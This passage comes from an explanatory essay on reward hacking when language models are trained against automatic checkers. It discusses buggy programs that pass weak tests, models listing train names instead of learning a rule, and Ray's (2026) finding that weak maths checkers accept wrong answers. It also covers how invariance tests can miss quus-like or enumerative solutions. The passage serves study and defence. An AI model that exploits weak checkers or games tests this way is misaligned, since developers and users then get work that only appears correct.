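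About half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. But the models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over the 400 steps. This result probably differs from the train result because a list of names works on every train puzzle, while a program with a bug that three tests happen to miss is useful only for that task. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still find a trick that works across tasks.

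Developers can look for such tricks before they train anything. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated deliberately wrong answers and compared a weak checker with a strict one. When the weak checker was a deliberately faulty mathematics checker, a simple search needed at most two attempts in 94 of 100 trials to find a wrong answer that it accepted. Ray also tested math-verify, a widely used mathematics checker. It accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray classed as wrong, all of which mentioned the right number without properly giving it as the final answer. A stricter program accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the 60 wrong ones, but it could read fewer of the formats, and Ray warns that strict checkers may reject valid answers in practice.

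### What a change of names or size can miss

If a tester changes only what the rule ignores and a correct answer becomes wrong, the model doesn't follow the rule in all cases. Changing nothing else is hard, because longer numbers take more tokens and random strings are harder to copy than words. A drop in accuracy may come from trouble reading or writing the input, which is why the column markers and the count of misnamed actions matter.

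A program that answers 5 to every sum passes any test that checks only whether the answer stays the same after a change. Checking that the answers are also correct may still not be enough. A program that computes quus instead of addition would pass if the tester only swapped the numbers in sums where both are below 57, because quus matches addition there and gives the same result in either order.

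Testing with renamed trains has similar limits. In the two-train example, "has a red car" and "has no blue car" both still fit after the renaming, but they give different answers for a train with a single green car. A model could also list the eastbound trains by description instead of by name, saying that a train goes east if it has a short red car with two wheels, or a long green car with three, and so on until every eastbound train is covered. If no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, this list passes both checks, so Helff and colleagues would not have seen it as a gap between their two scores. Training against renamed trains would reward it too.

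Most such lists would fail on new trains sorted by the same rule, and a train with only a green car would distinguish the two color rules. Each addition excludes some rival rules, but Kripke's skeptic would point out that others always remain.
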